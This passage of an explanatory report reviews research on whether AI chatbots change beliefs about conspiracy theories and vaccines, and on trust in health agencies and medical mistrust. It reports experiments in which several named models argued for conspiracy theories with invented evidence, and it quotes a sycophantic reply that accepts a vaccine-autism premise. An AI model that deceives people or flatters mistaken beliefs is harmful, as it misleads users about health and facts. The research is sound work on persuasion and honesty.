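In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who had argued with the model than in the comparison group. Belief ended below 50 for 27.4% of them, compared with 2.4% of the others. In the second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. Costello and colleagues contacted the first group again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation. Belief in other conspiracy theories, which nobody had discussed, also fell by about 3 points. A professional fact-checker checked 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

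The paper's exact figures may still change, and *Science* has attached a warning to it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Costello and colleagues told the journal that their published analysis did not apply the screening rules as the paper described them, and that a coding error had put stray rows in the public dataset. They say the corrected results match the originals in direction, significance and size, and *Science* was evaluating those results when it issued the notice. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students have reproduced the finding in two experiments. Later experiments with new samples have also found it, so the errors are unlikely to account for it.

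### Removing one ingredient at a time

There are three main explanations for the effect. The first is that the model can draw on more relevant facts than almost any human opponent and use them to address a person's own reasons. The second is that people may defer to an AI because it seems neutral or clever. The third is that a patient, private conversation may make people less defensive. Which explanation is right matters for warranted trust, because someone who defers to a machine for its apparent neutrality, or warms to its manner, would continue to do so even if its facts became less accurate.

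In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to separate these explanations by changing one feature of the original conversation at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 people in total. If belief falls less without a feature, the effect partly depended on it. If belief falls just as far, the effect doesn't need that feature, although it might still add something in other circumstances.

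| Version | What the researchers changed | People | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1 (GPT-4)** | | | |
| Baseline | Nothing | 333 | 10.9 |
| Overt | They told participants the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| Adversarial | They presented the conversation as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| Just-the-Facts | They told the AI to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
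| Concise | They told the AI to be brief, which halved the length | 137 | 13.8 |
| Abstracted Summary | They left the participant's evidence out of the rated sentence | 164 | 13.3 |
| Belief-First Rating | They asked for the rating before the evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
| No Facts | They told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |
| **Experiment 2 (GPT-5.2)** | | | |
| Baseline | Nothing | 336 | 14.6 |
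| Single Message | They replaced the conversation with one tailored message | 364 | 11.8 |
| Control | They had participants chat about something else | 203 | 1.4 |

Only the No Facts version clearly weakened the effect, cutting it to about a third. In that version, 5.7% of the people who began above 50 ended below it, compared with 16.5% in the baseline.

Two of the versions tested whether the way the researchers measured belief had produced the change. Neither made a detectable difference. People might also become less sure of a belief just by stopping to think about it. An article on Brewminate describes an experiment in which this happened with or without a chatbot. But the control group in *Just the Facts* also wrote out their theories and evidence, and their belief hardly moved.

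The results for the other versions are less precise than they look in the table. The groups were small, so each comparison in the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the baseline effect. Disclosing the AI's aim may have reduced the effect by as much as six points or increased it by two. Still, Costello and colleagues estimate a probability of 97% or more that any given version except No Facts kept at least half of the effect. An assistant can probably tell people that it hopes to change their minds and still change them.

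The Overt and Adversarial versions are weaker tests of the source explanation than they seem. Their instructions, like those in the baseline version, also assured participants that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental", so nobody in these experiments talked to an AI that the researchers had introduced as partial.

The No Facts version also removed several features along with the facts, as Costello and colleagues accept. Its instructions ruled out counterevidence, alternative explanations, critical thinking and any other appeal to reason, but still required the AI to say that the theory was false. Specific factual claims fell from about 13 per conversation to fewer than one. The AI instead used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and 91% of its opening messages asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. A believer might well feel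 lectured by this, so some of the lost effect could come from what the AI added.

Other results also suggest that evidence lowered belief. In the Just-the-Facts version, the AI did much less to build rapport, and belief fell just as far. When the researchers asked participants whose belief had fallen what had persuaded them, they mostly credited the AI's facts and logic, though people are not always good judges of that. In data from the first 2024 experiment, belief fell more among people who said they were willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence.

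Back-and-forth conversation seems to matter less. A single message kept an estimated 79% of the effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. Conversation may increase trust more than it changes beliefs. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State study in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was false.

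### How much the source still matters

Before the conversation, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" on a seven-point scale. Costello and colleagues combined data from their second experiment and the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 people. Belief fell by about 2.1 points more for each extra point of trust. Even among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, the conversation lowered belief by 10.7 points more than an unrelated chat did.

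Costello and colleagues measured institutional trust, which is distinct from trust in AI, only in the second 2024 experiment. People with more institutional trust changed their beliefs more, and this trust ranked first in a statistical search for factors that made the effect larger or smaller. The effect appeared in every group that the search identified, ranging from about 7 points to about 21. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, James Paterson cites this research to suggest that AI could reach young people who no longer trust institutions. The experiments support a weaker claim, because distrustful people changed their beliefs less than trusting people did. If everyone used such a chatbot, it could widen the gap between the two groups.

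Researchers can test whether the source matters by keeping the messages the same and changing who seems to send them, as Hovland and Weiss did with *Pravda* and Oppenheimer. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was an "expert", although everyone was talking to GPT-4o. The 506 participants who discussed a conspiracy theory lowered their belief by about 10 points on average, and the label made no significant difference. However, in comments afterwards, 21% of the "expert" group suspected an AI and only 45% clearly described a human.

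*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result with people more like the mother in the vaccine example. Its 554 American and British participants had negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory. Belief fell by 7 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13 among those who thought the same model was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral, and this seemed to account for much of the gap. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* also reports that people find a model less persuasive when they think it takes sides.

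The gap may be smaller than it looks. Ballot and colleagues left out 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which left about 180 in the human group. Such sceptics may be harder to persuade of anything. If the 87 had stayed in and not moved at all, the average fall in that group would have been about 9 points, much closer to the AI's 7. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the result depends on who was left out.

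A large effect appears to require facts, and the source appears to raise or lower its size, perhaps more on health than on other subjects. This is more encouraging for the health agency than Hovland and Weiss's findings. The chatbot's facts may have been harder to discount because it answered each person's own reasons, whereas the students in Hovland and Weiss's study read a general article.

### Who took part and what they believed

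All of this evidence comes from people who take online surveys for money, and the researchers excluded many of them. In *Just the Facts*, 3,988 people entered the first experiment and 1,290 were included in the analysis. Most of this loss is harmless, since 1,828 of those excluded had no conspiracy belief to discuss. The second experiment excluded 483 people for using a phone, which matters more because many people use assistants on their phones. Participants signed up without knowing that the study was about conspiracies, so believers had no special reason to stay away. But people who think universities are part of the conspiracy may never take university surveys.

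Paying participants also hides how many people would otherwise dismiss the chatbot. The mother who closed the window would have had a reason to stay for all three rounds if she had been paid. Costello and colleagues thought it "quite unlikely" that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot. The experiments therefore show what can happen once a distrustful person is listening, but provide little evidence about how to get her to listen.

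Another objection is that participants may not have cared much about their theories, even though they were confident in them. Average confidence ratings were above 80 in both experiments in *Just the Facts*, and belief fell even among the most confident fifth. But a person can be sure that somebody helped Lee Harvey Oswald and lose nothing by changing her mind. John F. Kennedy's assassination was the most common subject in the 2024 experiments, at about 15% of conversations, while health made up about 8%.

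Costello and colleagues also asked how important the theory was to each person's worldview. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, the versions that used evidence lowered belief by 8.0 points among people who called the theory very or extremely important. In the 2024 data, the effect was only 5.8 points among those who chose the top of the scale, with a margin of error running from nearly zero to 11. This is consistent with what the cognitive scientist Kerem Oktar told Nautilus, that information alone shouldn't have a large and robust effect on a belief that serves a function for the person who holds it. A theory that holds a group of friends together would be an example.

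Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) provide contrary evidence in *Dialogues on Democracy*. They studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election, a subject closely tied to political identity. Conversations with an AI lowered belief in those claims, most of all among the strongest deniers. Reaching people early may still help. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested the method on new theories in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, and Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that it worked before the beliefs had become entrenched.

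Some conspiracies are real. In the 2024 experiments, 1.2% of participants, or about 26 people, named one that was unambiguously true, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of experiments on mind control. The model had instructions to argue against these theories too. Belief in them rose slightly on average, but with so few people the true effect could have been large in either direction. A community that officials have deceived would have good reason to avoid a chatbot designed to talk people out of their suspicions.

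The Just-the-Facts version suggests a way around this. Its instructions told the AI to say which claims about the theory were true, which were false, and what that meant for the theory as a whole. An assistant that does this could tell a person that she was right about MK Ultra. Some news chatbots go further and set out several viewpoints. In *Just the Facts*, dropping the aim of persuading people had no detectable downside, so there is little reason to keep it.

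### The same method in the service of falsehood

The 2024 experiments could not show whether participants were responding to good evidence or to anything that resembled it, because nearly everything the model told them was true. So although sound reasoning is one of Jacovi and colleagues' two sources of warranted trust, the participants' changes of mind are not enough to show that their trust in the chatbot was warranted.

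Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI model to argue for or against it. Except where noted in the table, the models were allowed to lie. A fact-checking program classed about 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

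| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory (points) | Change when told to argue against it (points) | False claims when told to argue for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
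| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – | 3.6% |

Most models raised belief in a conspiracy theory when arguing for it about as much as they lowered belief when arguing against it. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after standard GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. Jones and colleagues had already found that advisers could win arguments about puzzles even when they were wrong, and here models did the same with claims about the real world.

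In the first of the four experiments, participants trusted AI more after a model misled them. Trust rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people who heard the case for the conspiracy and by 0.37 among those who heard the case against it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy also rated the arguments as stronger and more informative. Costello and colleagues suggest that a model arguing for a theory seemed less hostile because participants had chosen theories they found partly credible. This resembles the effect of flattery, since people like agreement whether or not it is deserved.

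This comes close to the test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed, because the answers got much worse and trust rose slightly more. Being persuaded by evidence shows that a person responds to reasons, which is useful to know about people whom many psychologists had considered beyond persuasion. But it does not by itself show that their trust is warranted, because they can respond only to what they can see, and within a short conversation an invented laboratory report looks much like a real one.

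People could tell the difference to some extent. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. In the fourth, participants also wrote mock social media posts. The share willing to post in favour of a theory fell by about 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it, but rose by less than 9 points with any model after they heard the case for it. People may be more careful about what they repeat than about what they privately believe. Since all participants began unsure, the experiments do not show whether a model could mislead a firm sceptic as easily.

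Corrections also worked. When a second conversation exposed the false claims in the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended below where it had started. The participant with the aircraft theory finished at 10% belief. But the researchers corrected the claims immediately and admitted the deception. Like the answer key in Jones and colleagues' experiments, these corrections gave participants feedback that ordinary users seldom get.

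A more practical protection is to tell the assistant to use only accurate arguments. With this instruction, GPT-4o became far worse at promoting conspiracy theories but stayed about as good at debunking them. In roughly 15% of conversations it did not argue for the theory, and often argued against it instead. GPT-5.2 behaved this way without the instruction. Even with permission to invent evidence, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to support it, and refused in another 15.6%.

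This partly restores the link between trust and trustworthiness. An honest assistant has fewer good arguments for a false claim than for a true one, so a person who judges it by its arguments will usually do better than one who judges a liar that way. But true statements can still mislead. Even under the accuracy instruction, when GPT-4o did argue for a conspiracy, it kept 64% of its usual effect by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which checking each fact would not have exposed.

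Whether it is wise to be persuaded by an assistant's evidence therefore depends on the assistant's honesty, and users can tell little about that from the conversation itself. In the experiment with standard GPT-4o, 22.8% of the model's claims were false when it promoted conspiracies, compared with 4.5% when it debunked them, yet participants rated it about equally unbiased in both roles.

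## Parents unsure about the HPV vaccine

Parents who are unsure about a vaccine have to decide whether to book an appointment, whereas people who change their minds about a conspiracy theory seldom have to act on it. Parents can also read an official leaflet, so a chatbot is worth having only if it does something the leaflet doesn't.

Human papillomavirus (HPV) spreads mainly through sexual contact and can cause cervical and other cancers. The vaccine prevents about 90% of the cancers linked to the virus, but only around 60% of American adolescents have been vaccinated. The HPV vaccine divides people along party lines less than the COVID-19 vaccine does, so it is a fairly mild test case for distrust.

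### A chatbot against an official leaflet

For *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (2025), Sehgal, Rai and colleagues recruited parents in the United States, Britain and Canada through two websites that pay people to take surveys. Each parent had a child aged 11 to 17 (12 to 17 in Britain) who, as far as the parent knew, had not had the vaccine. On average, the parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

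Most of these parents seem to have been unsure rather than opposed. When they rated the importance of various reasons out of 100, side effects averaged 70, the child not being sexually active 65, and "not believing in vaccinations" only 32. Still, only 52% had had a COVID-19 vaccine themselves.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,297 parents to four groups. One group of 324 got no message. Another 325 parents read about 600 words on the HPV vaccine from their own country's health agency. The other two groups, of 324 each, chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to encourage vaccination and gave it each parent's main reason for hesitating. In one group, it wrote in its default style, often with paragraphs and bullet points. In the other, it used a conversational tone and no more than three sentences per message. Reading and chatting both lasted at least three minutes.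 Immediately afterwards, then 15 and 45 days later, parents again rated how likely they were to have their child vaccinated.

| Points above the no-message group (95% range) | At once | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official leaflet | 13.5 (9.2 to 17.8) | 6.1 (2.4 to 9.8) | 5.9 (2.1 to 9.7) |
| Chatbot, default style | 12.1 (7.6 to 16.7) | 3.3 (−0.4 to 6.9) | 3.7 (−0.1 to 7.5) |
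| Chatbot, short messages | 8.4 (4.3 to 12.5) | 3.8 (0.3 to 7.3) | 3.0 (−0.7 to 6.6) |

Both chatbots beat no message at first, but neither beat the leaflet, and after 45 days only the leaflet still had a statistically significant effect. This is weak evidence that the leaflet's effect lasted longer, because the default chatbot only just missed significance at 45 days. When Sehgal and colleagues compared the leaflet directly with each chatbot at that point, the gaps were 2 to 3 points and could easily be due to chance. The only clear difference came at the start, when the chatbot with short messages did 5 points worse than the leaflet.

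*JAMA Network Open* published the trial in June 2026. The main analysis covers all 1,297 parents and fills in missing answers with statistical estimates. The preprint's figure of 930 includes only those who finished and passed quality checks, and their immediate results were similar.

In Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026), the senior author, Sharath Chandra Guntuku, says, "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test." Most of the debunking experiments did roughly that by comparing the chatbot with a chat about something else, so they don't show whether a good article would have worked as well.

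The leaflet had an advantage because the researchers made parents spend three minutes on it, and few people may read a health agency's page for that long by choice. Parents spent over a minute longer with the default chatbot than with the leaflet and rated the chatbot as more empathetic, but it persuaded them no better. In an exploratory analysis, parents ended up keener on the vaccine after conversations that referred to trusted experts, and less keen after conversations with more personal empathy. This is weak evidence that empathy put parents off, because the chatbot may have shown more of it to parents who were already more reluctant.

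Some parents dismissed the chatbots altogether. Of the 648 assigned to one, 72 (11%) opened the survey but left without giving a final rating, compared with 9 of the 325 (3%) assigned to the leaflet. Technical problems may explain some of the difference. But these parents were being paid for a three-minute chat, and more would probably leave if they were not paid.

No group reported significantly more vaccinations than the no-message group. By day 45, parents reported that 82 children had been vaccinated, too few for a precise comparison. The odds of vaccination were 1.7 times as high with the default chatbot as with no message, but the plausible range runs from slightly lower odds to more than three times as high. The researchers had also wanted 431 parents per group but got about 324. Parents who change their minds still have to find a clinic and time to go, and 45 days may not be long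 enough.

Longer access to a chatbot may help. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, a trial in China, 7.1% of parents who had a chatbot for two weeks got their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of parents who received usual care. Most of the 7.1% had only booked an appointment, and just 17 of the 1,294 girls in the chatbot group had been vaccinated. The trial did not test giving parents a good leaflet and two weeks to think about it, so the chatbot may have contributed less to the difference than it seems.

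The official leaflet's success is somewhat reassuring for a health agency that fears people will discount whatever it publishes. But Sehgal and colleagues did not vary the name on the leaflet, so they could not measure how much the source helped or hurt. A clinician also checked 50 of the chatbots' replies and found all of them accurate, so the trial could not show whether these parents would have caught a false one.

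### Five weeks with an assistant in Hong Kong

In *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*, Li, Li and colleagues gave people far more time and also measured trust in government. They recruited 177 Hong Kong adults who had refused the COVID-19 vaccine or taken it only because a government, school or employer required it. Nearly all had taken it, and 78% had received three doses.

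Ninety-one participants spent about an hour a week for five weeks on an online course with a built-in chatbot. The chatbot used *motivational interviewing*, a style of counselling that avoids arguing and helps people talk through their mixed feelings. The other 86 participants got weekly messages directing them to government websites on the same subjects. The chatbot did not significantly reduce vaccine hesitancy, the trial's main measure. It did raise people's readiness to be vaccinated from 2.7 to 4.5 out of 10, while the other group went from 2.4 to 3.1. Three months later, the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

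Li and colleagues also asked how far people trusted the Hong Kong government to provide the best possible information about the vaccine.

| Trust in the government's vaccine information (0 to 100) | Before | After five weeks | Three months later | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 40.7 | 55.6 | 47.2 | 48.6 |
| Government websites | 42.0 | 44.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 |

The gap was barely statistically significant after five weeks and not significant at later measurements. Li and colleagues also removed outlying scores before their analysis, which makes a borderline result harder to rely on.

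Even if the rise was real, nothing in the trial made the government more trustworthy during those five weeks. The extra trust is therefore warranted only if people had trusted the government too little and learned something true about it. One participant had thought that the government produced and promoted the vaccines too fast, and she was responding to evidence when she said the data on safety and side effects reassured her. But one of the five parts of the course was about the government's efforts against the pandemic, and a government that had done badly could commission the same kind of lesson. Any trust that came from that part would not be warranted.

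### Who asks chatbots about health, and why

Researchers recruited the people in both trials, but polls by KFF, an American health policy research organisation, describe people who go to chatbots on their own. KFF (2026) surveyed 2,480 adults in May 2026 and found that 29% used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Use was more common among people under 50 and among Hispanic adults, and varied little with income or education.

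An earlier KFF poll, published in March, found that 32% of respondents had used AI for health in the past year, compared with 80% who had asked a doctor. Among those who had used AI, 19% cited being unable to afford a health care provider as a major reason, and 18% cited not having a regular one. PBS also lists reasons closer to distrust, such as feeling ignored or dismissed by a provider. So some people use a chatbot because they doubt doctors, but those who use one because they can't see a doctor may have no objection to official advice.

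In the March poll, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it to give reliable health information, compared with about two in ten non-users. In January 2026, only 44% of adults had at least some confidence in federal agencies to make recommendations about childhood vaccines, and confidence was low in both parties (51% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans).

Among people who used AI for health at least monthly, 69% were also confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot, compared with 51% of everyone else. Jones and colleagues' experiments give little reason to trust this confidence, since people who rated themselves knowledgeable were as easy to mislead as anyone else.

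### Whether chatbots spread the autism myth

In the May survey, KFF also asked about the false claim that the MMR vaccine has been proven to cause autism. Among adults who used AI for health advice at least weekly, 35% said the claim was definitely or probably true, compared with 20% of those who never used it for that. The link remained after KFF adjusted for factors such as age, education, race and party.

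The survey collected answers from each person only once, so it cannot show whether chatbot use came before belief in the myth. Somebody who already distrusts vaccines may stop asking her doctor and start asking a chatbot. She may also have picked up the myth on social media, where the gap between users and non-users is larger. Among weekly users of social media for health, 37% accepted the myth, compared with 16% of those who never used it that way.

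Lacking a trusted doctor may also explain part of the gap between weekly chatbot users and non-users. According to a KFF news release, 39% of people without a health care provider they trusted to answer their questions accepted the myth, compared with 24% of people who had one. This 15-point gap is the same size as the chatbot gap, so a lack of trusted doctors could explain the whole chatbot gap only if every weekly user lacked one and every non-user had one. That is impossible, because 20% of adults are weekly users and only 16% lack a trusted provider. A broader distrust of medicine could account for more of the chatbot gap, and KFF did not report adjusting for it.

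Chatbots' answers also make them an unlikely main cause of parents' doubts. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) put vaccine safety questions to six assistants, using invented users whose stated views ranged from strong scepticism to strong acceptance. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 (anti-vaccine) to 10 (the scientific consensus). GPT, DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemma averaged at least 9.62 when the user expressed no view, and they kept to the consensus whatever view the user expressed. Claude averaged 8.44 when the user expressed no view, but at least 9.87 for every kind of user who did, including strong sceptics. A single AI judge is a weak check, and real parents may ask vaguer or more leading questions.

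Leading questions can draw out a worse kind of answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how vaccines cause autism. One reply refers to "various theories" and calls the science "complex and still debated". The paper classes this modest-sounding reply as sycophantic because it accepts the user's mistaken assumption and never mentions the consensus. The better reply says that there is strong evidence against a link and that the original study was retracted for fraud. If weekly users often get replies like the first, chatbots could be adding to belief in the myth after all. KFF did not ask which chatbots people used, as GMX notes, or what the chatbots had told them.

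### When a health agency turns against the evidence

An assistant can usually answer a vaccine question by citing the national health agency. In the United States this became harder on 19 November 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its page on vaccines and autism. CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* reports that the CDC had previously said on the page that studies show no link. In the new text, the CDC says the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based because "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism".

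The revised page cited no new research, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Debra Houry, a senior CDC official who had resigned that August, told the paper that she had spoken to several CDC scientists and none had known about the change. The heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" stayed, with an asterisk. KFF Health News reports that it stayed because of a promise that Senator Bill Cassidy said he had secured before he voted to confirm Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist, as health secretary.

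A spokesman for Kennedy's department told CBS News that studies had "not definitively ruled out potential associations" and that health agencies had ignored some research on possible biological mechanisms. The first point is true but misleading, because no study can rule out every possible effect. If a study compared 500,000 vaccinated children with 500,000 unvaccinated children and found that exactly 2% of each group were autistic, its margin of error would be about 5.5 children in 10,000. It would rule out a larger effect, but not an extra 3 cases in 10,000. A bigger study would shrink the margin but not eliminate it. By the new page's standard, nobody could say that a vaccine does not cause something. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics told Good Morning America that more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people, had looked for a link and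 not found one.

The CDC's new wording came after the people in charge had changed, and it agreed with what the new health secretary had long believed, so it was not an admission against interest. But a parent who already doubted the CDC could mistake it for one, and such admissions are usually persuasive.

Many doctors now trust the CDC less. John Snyder, a Massachusetts paediatrician, used to send worried families to the agency's website. In *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026), he calls it "a completely unreputable source of information", and some of his colleagues now write guidance themselves. Among the general public, KFF's polls found no notable change in belief in the myth that vaccines cause autism, although at least half of adults were unsure either way and could presumably still be swayed.

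Since the change, tests of assistants have mostly covered vaccines in general, not the page itself, and they suggest that the leading assistants did not follow the CDC. The audit with invented users dates from September 2026. The next month, *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) described an informal test by a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. ChatGPT answered that the best evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism, and also cited the CDC's advice to give two doses.

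ChatGPT did worse when the testers asked for key papers on the MMR vaccine's risks. It said it would separate papers on real side effects from papers that later research had contradicted or journals had retracted, but it didn't list any papers. A parent who already suspects a cover-up would probably take that as evidence for it.

Some assistants are restricted to official sources. In September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot billed as giving answers "only from official government sources". In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, the physician Céline Gounder reports that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. She asked it 37 questions and got both right and wrong answers. Restricting an assistant to official sources protects users from invented references, but the assistant will also repeat any error the officials make.

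### What to tell a parent about the page

Suppose the mother with the MMR question finds the CDC page and asks an assistant whether this means she was right all along. The assistant could cite the page as the official position, which would mislead her. It could answer from the studies without mentioning the page, but she would notice the omission. Or it could call the question debated, as the sycophantic reply did.

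An honest assistant would start with the evidence that large studies have looked for a link between the vaccine and autism and have not found one. It would then tell the parent that the CDC used to say the same on its website, but changed the wording in November 2025 without citing new research. It would include the health department's defence of the change and explain why "not ruled out" is true of almost everything. It would also name the vaccine's actual side effects, such as fever and, more rarely, seizures brought on by fever. Finally, it would give her the studies and sources outside the US government, so that she could check the answer without relying on the CDC or the assistant.

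She might fairly object that the assistant trusts the CDC only when it likes what the CDC says. To answer her, the assistant needs a rule that it would apply whether or not it agreed with the agency. An agency's statements deserve some trust because its scientists review the evidence first. A statement that changes without new evidence and, apparently, without the scientists' knowledge loses that support, whichever party is in power. If a sound CDC study found a link, the assistant would have to change its answer under the same rule, and it could tell her so. An assistant that had always cited the studies as well as the agency could answer her objection more easily.

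The rule still allows an assistant to use some CDC information. A poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, cited by KFF, found that 67% of Americans were confident that career scientists at federal health agencies provide trustworthy information, while 43% were confident in the agencies' leaders. An assistant can make the same distinction, using the CDC's count of measles cases while rejecting its page on autism. The CDC's new childhood vaccine schedule needs more care because, by early March 2026, 29 states and Washington, D.C., had announced that they would no longer fully follow it. An assistant that cites the schedule should give its date and mention that paediatricians may advise something else.

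Nobody seems to have tested an answer like this on parents. It might help the mother reject one bad page, or it might convince her to ignore all health agencies, even when they're right. Researchers could test this by giving some parents only the studies and others the studies plus an account of how the page changed, then asking both groups about a different vaccine on which the CDC's advice is still sound.

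## Black Americans, medical mistrust and health chatbots

The CDC helped run one of the most notorious experiments in American medicine. From 1932 to 1972 its parent agency, the US Public Health Service, followed hundreds of poor Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, most of whom had syphilis, to see how the disease progressed. The researchers told the men they had "bad blood", let them think the tests were treatment, discouraged them from seeing other doctors, and withheld penicillin after it became the standard cure in the mid-1940s. By the time the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972, most of the men had died.

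*More on the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis* (White, 2020) corrects two common simplifications. Some of the men did receive treatment, including penicillin, and Black-run institutions such as the Tuskegee Institute coordinated local work for the study. A man deciding whether to go for a spinal tap could see that familiar institutions were involved, but he could not tell from their involvement what the doctors intended.

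### The effect on other patients

The news may also have harmed men who were not in the study. In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, Alsan and Wanamaker (2016) reasoned that it would most alarm people who resembled the victims, so they focused on Black men aged 45 to 74 and how close they lived to Tuskegee. They measured how these men's doctor visits and death rates changed after 1972, subtracted the change among white men or Black women, and checked whether the remaining difference was larger nearer Tuskegee. This should remove the effect of anything that affected all Black men nationwide or everyone in a region, such as a shortage of hospitals.

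Among Black men, living one standard deviation closer to Tuskegee was associated with 1.29 fewer outpatient contacts with a doctor per year relative to white men, and 0.97 fewer relative to Black women. Those differences equal 20% to 30% of the average number of contacts Black men had before the disclosure. It was also associated with a rise in Black men's death rates of about 4% relative to white men and 7% relative to Black women. Alsan and Wanamaker calculated that the disclosure reduced the life expectancy of a 45-year-old Black man by up to 1.4 years, or about 35% of the 1980 life expectancy gap between Black and white men.

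Others doubt this, mostly because the finding depends so heavily on distance from Tuskegee. The Incidental Economist's *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* points out that a circle around Tuskegee covers almost exactly the Deep South, where Black men's health could have suffered for many other reasons. It also asks why Black women, who must have heard the same news, did not react the same way. Alsan and Wanamaker have a partial answer. The pattern held when they looked only within the South, and it was weaker in at least 92% of the tests that centred the circle elsewhere.

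The evidence that mistrust caused the change is weaker. The Incidental Economist's *Trust in doctors, care seeking, and men's health* notes that the survey Alsan and Wanamaker used included a question about trust in doctors only in 1998, so it cannot show whether trust near Tuskegee fell in 1972 or had always been low. In *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, the economist Robert Kaestner reexamined the data and found no credible evidence that the Tuskegee study had raised Black men's mortality. Econ Journal Watch (2024), which published his critique, invited Alsan and Wanamaker to reply.

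Later work with the same approach has the same weakness. The University of Georgia's *Study underlines role of past injustices in medical mistrust* reports that Black residents of counties within 750 miles of Tuskegee were slower than white residents to get vaccinated against COVID-19. That radius includes Chicago and Washington, D.C., so the finding is weak evidence of an effect specific to Tuskegee.

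Fear of doctors does not always keep people away from them, either. The Tuskegee Legacy Project separately measured people's fear of being guinea pigs in medical research and their willingness to take part (Claudio, 2007, *Environmental Justice*). Black respondents were more afraid than white ones but about equally willing. It seems safest to say that Tuskegee gave Black Americans a good reason for mistrust, that it probably kept some men from doctors, and that nobody knows how many died as a result.

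Atlanta Black Star's *Tuskegee Experiment to Blame for Drop in Life Expectancy* reports a different objection from the historian Susan Reverby, who thought the estimate made mistrust look like a thing of the past.

### Discrimination now

In *Racial and ethnic differences in social determinants of health among patients*, Al-Hasan, Rich and colleagues (2025) surveyed 833 people with newly diagnosed liver cancer in Texas and Florida. Among Black patients, 12.2% said doctors had treated them poorly or unfairly because of their race or ethnicity, compared with 3.5% of white patients. And 22.6% of Black patients said doctors hide information from people of their group, compared with 5.5% of white patients.

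On the survey's overall scale, 14.2% of Black patients and 0.7% of white patients had high mistrust, though the white figure amounts to about two people. Roughly six in seven Black patients did not have high mistrust, so a chatbot designed on the assumption that every Black user is suspicious of medicine would be wrong about most of them. The survey covered only people who had already come to a hospital, which the most mistrustful may avoid.

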